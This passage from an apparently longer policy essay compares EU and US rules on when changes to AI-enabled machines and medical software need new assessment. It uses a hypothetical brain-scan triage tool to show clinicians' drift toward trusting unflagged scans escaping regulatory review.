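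The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly. An old system whose design stays largely the same could therefore gain a great deal of effective authority and remain exempt.

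The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, also uses the phrase "substantial modification", but more narrowly. A physical or digital change to a machine counts only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the existing safety controls, or extra measures to ensure the machine's stability or mechanical strength. Software that makes a robot arm faster might increase the risk without being a substantial modification, if the existing fence is still adequate.

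The regulation does, however, contain one of the clearest legal limits on command authority. A control system that evolves through learning must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A robot may learn a better way to stack boxes, but not to reach past its boundary. This limit applies at all times, whether or not anyone notices a modification or considers it important enough to report.

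### Changes agreed in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical software before sale. A manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. Machine-learning software fits this system poorly because manufacturers may want to retrain it often. The National Academies point out that a system working in an open environment will keep encountering new situations, so someone has to collect data on them, retrain the model and check it again.

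Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power in December 2022 to approve predetermined change control plans. The FDA's final guidance for AI, issued in December 2024, describes three parts of a plan: the changes the company intends to make, the methods for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

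Such a plan resembles a software agent's permission ceiling. The device can change within the limit, but the company needs new permission to exceed it. A poorly written plan could allow a slow decline. Suppose a triage tool detects 95% of bleeds, and the plan accepts any update that detects no more than one percentage point fewer than the previous version. After ten updates, the tool could detect only 85%, even though every update passed. If the plan instead compares each update with the version the FDA cleared, the detection rate cannot fall below 94%. The FDA asks companies to consider the cumulative effect of their changes, which should reveal that comparing each update only with the previous version is inadequate.

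Even under the second plan, negative flips could go unnoticed unless the company also included a limit on new errors. They could occur, for example, in a type of bleed that radiologists have learned to leave to the software.

### A triage tool that becomes a way to rule patients out

Consider a hypothetical tool that examines brain scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologists' worklist. A hospital takes 1,000 scans a month, and 50 show a bleed. The tool flags 45 of these and 95 of the 950 scans without one, leaving 860 unflagged:

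share of unflagged scans without a bleed = 855 / 860 = 99.4%

As long as radiologists read every scan with equal care, the five patients the tool misses only wait longer for a diagnosis. But staff soon learn that an unflagged scan is almost always clear. On busy nights they begin to only glance at these scans, and eventually some doctors send patients home before a radiologist has read the scan. The tool's accuracy has not changed, but its errors can now cause a missed diagnosis instead of a delay.

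The FDA anticipated part of this. Its category for radiology triage software specifies that the software does not remove cases from the reading queue, and that normal care remains the default for every patient. In the EU, the tool would come under the Medical Device Regulation and, from August 2028, probably the AI Act's high-risk duties too. What happens next depends on who makes the change:

| Change | United States | EU |
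|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer adds a rule-out function | New FDA submission | New conformity assessment |
| Hospital adopts rule-out as a written policy | Usually none | Hospital may take on the manufacturer's legal duties |
| Staff drift into the practice | None | Probably none |

The manufacturer could not use a predetermined plan for the first change, because ruling patients out is a new intended use. The manufacturer would need evidence that patients without a flag can safely go without the usual reading, which is much harder to show than that flagged patients get help sooner.

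The two systems differ on the second change. The FDA generally does not regulate how doctors practise medicine, and doctors may use a legally sold device for an unapproved purpose. Under the EU's device law, someone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market can become subject to the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital's written policy would be strong evidence of such a change, though the hospital might argue that it had only changed its own procedure.

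Neither system handles the third well. Under US rules since 2021, a company's knowledge that doctors use its product in an unapproved way is not enough to show that the company intends that use. The company might learn that half its customers rely on the tool to rule patients out and still need no new clearance, provided it does not promote the practice. The rule is sound in that a company cannot control its customers and doctors sometimes find valuable new uses, but it also means that nobody has to assess the use that now matters most.

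In the EU, the hospital would not be following the instructions, and the manufacturer's monitoring after sale should detect this. If it did, the manufacturer would have to consider corrective action, such as an on-screen warning or a change to the display. This gives some protection, but it depends on staff reporting a habit they may not have noticed.

In April 2022, the FDA wrote to health-care providers about triage software that looks for blocked arteries in the brain. It warned that some users might not understand the software's intended use, and that relying on it for diagnosis could lead to injury or death. The agency also reminded providers that the software could miss blockages, but it did not require a new assessment of any product.

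### How well the triggers have worked

As written, these rules cover design changes better than changes in use. All nine address updates in some form, but only three provide a regular occasion to notice new habits of use, and none makes growing reliance a reason for a new assessment. The evidence on whether design changes are safer in practice as a result is old and mostly about conventional software.

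The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of these (79%), a software change made after the product first went on sale had introduced the fault. So even where the law covered design changes, many dangerous ones reached the market. These figures don't show how often changes fail, because nobody counted the changes that caused no recall.

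HSE's *Out of Control*, a study of 34 industrial incidents involving control systems, found that changes made after the plant had started up were the main cause of seven incidents, and operation and maintenance of five. With so few cases, the difference between seven and five means little. The 61508 Association cites the same study as finding that errors in the original specification caused almost half of the incidents. Most of the incidents happened before IEC 61508 existed, so they show why the industry wanted rules on modification, but not how well those rules work.

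Official records probably undercount changes in use. A recall requires a fault that the manufacturer can correct, and an investigator who finds that a doctor ignored a scan may record human error without asking whether the software encouraged the doctor to do so. The 79% is not enough to conclude that updates are more dangerous than changes in use, because recalls record problems caused by updates much more reliably.

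Rules can also trigger many assessments that each involve little scrutiny. *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) reports that between 1979 and 2012 the FDA approved 77 original applications for devices such as pacemakers and 5,829 supplements to them, with a median of 50 supplements per original. Many of the supplements concerned manufacturing or other small changes, and these figures don't show that the devices became unsafe. But a device that has changed 50 times may be very different from the one in the original application, and a review of the latest change may not reveal how much the device has changed overall.

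Regulators do sometimes act on how people habitually use a system. The 2023 recall of about two million Teslas concerned inadequate controls on drivers' attention, not a fault in the steering, but it came after years of crashes. When a design-change rule works, someone reviews the change before the public is exposed to it, whereas rules on use mostly take effect afterwards. This difference in timing is the best support for the claim that design changes are better covered.

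### Cost and delay

Manufacturers object that repeated assessments delay improvements, including those that make a product safer. This objection is reasonable for machine-learning software. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary clearance within 90 days of its own review time. A company that retrained its model every month and needed a clearance each time would always have about three versions waiting, while hospitals kept using a model with known errors.

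The FDA responds by reserving full review for changes that matter. Predetermined plans cover retraining that the company can describe in advance. Under the FDA's guidance on software changes, a company also usually needs no new clearance for an update that only strengthens cybersecurity or returns a device to its last cleared specification. This answers much of the objection, because the updates that are most urgent are often repairs. It helps less when a company discovers an unexpected improvement, since a plan covers only what the company foresaw.

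The 61508 Association argues that delaying an assessment saves nothing, because the work is the same and the results arrive too late to prevent expensive corrections. This is persuasive for a new plant, where engineers can fix a specification before anyone buys equipment, but less so for a small change to an old one. The association accepts that assessors can review a simple modification in a single step.

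The heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU in July 2025 to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. The European Commission later proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. It is hard to defend requiring companies to pass an assessment that is still being designed. But a lack of rules also causes problems for industry. In explaining why TS 22440 is needed, BSI notes that gaps in existing safety standards make it difficult for companies to adopt AI at all.

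Most of this argument concerns software updates, but a change in users' habits could also trigger a new assessment. This could be fairly cheap, because the hospital would monitor how people behave and the software would be reassessed only if that behaviour changed. A hospital would need about 40 test cases with wrong advice in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in effective authority from 0.2 to 0.5. It could use old scans with known diagnoses, so no patient would be at risk. Airport security services already test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and counting how many the screeners notice.
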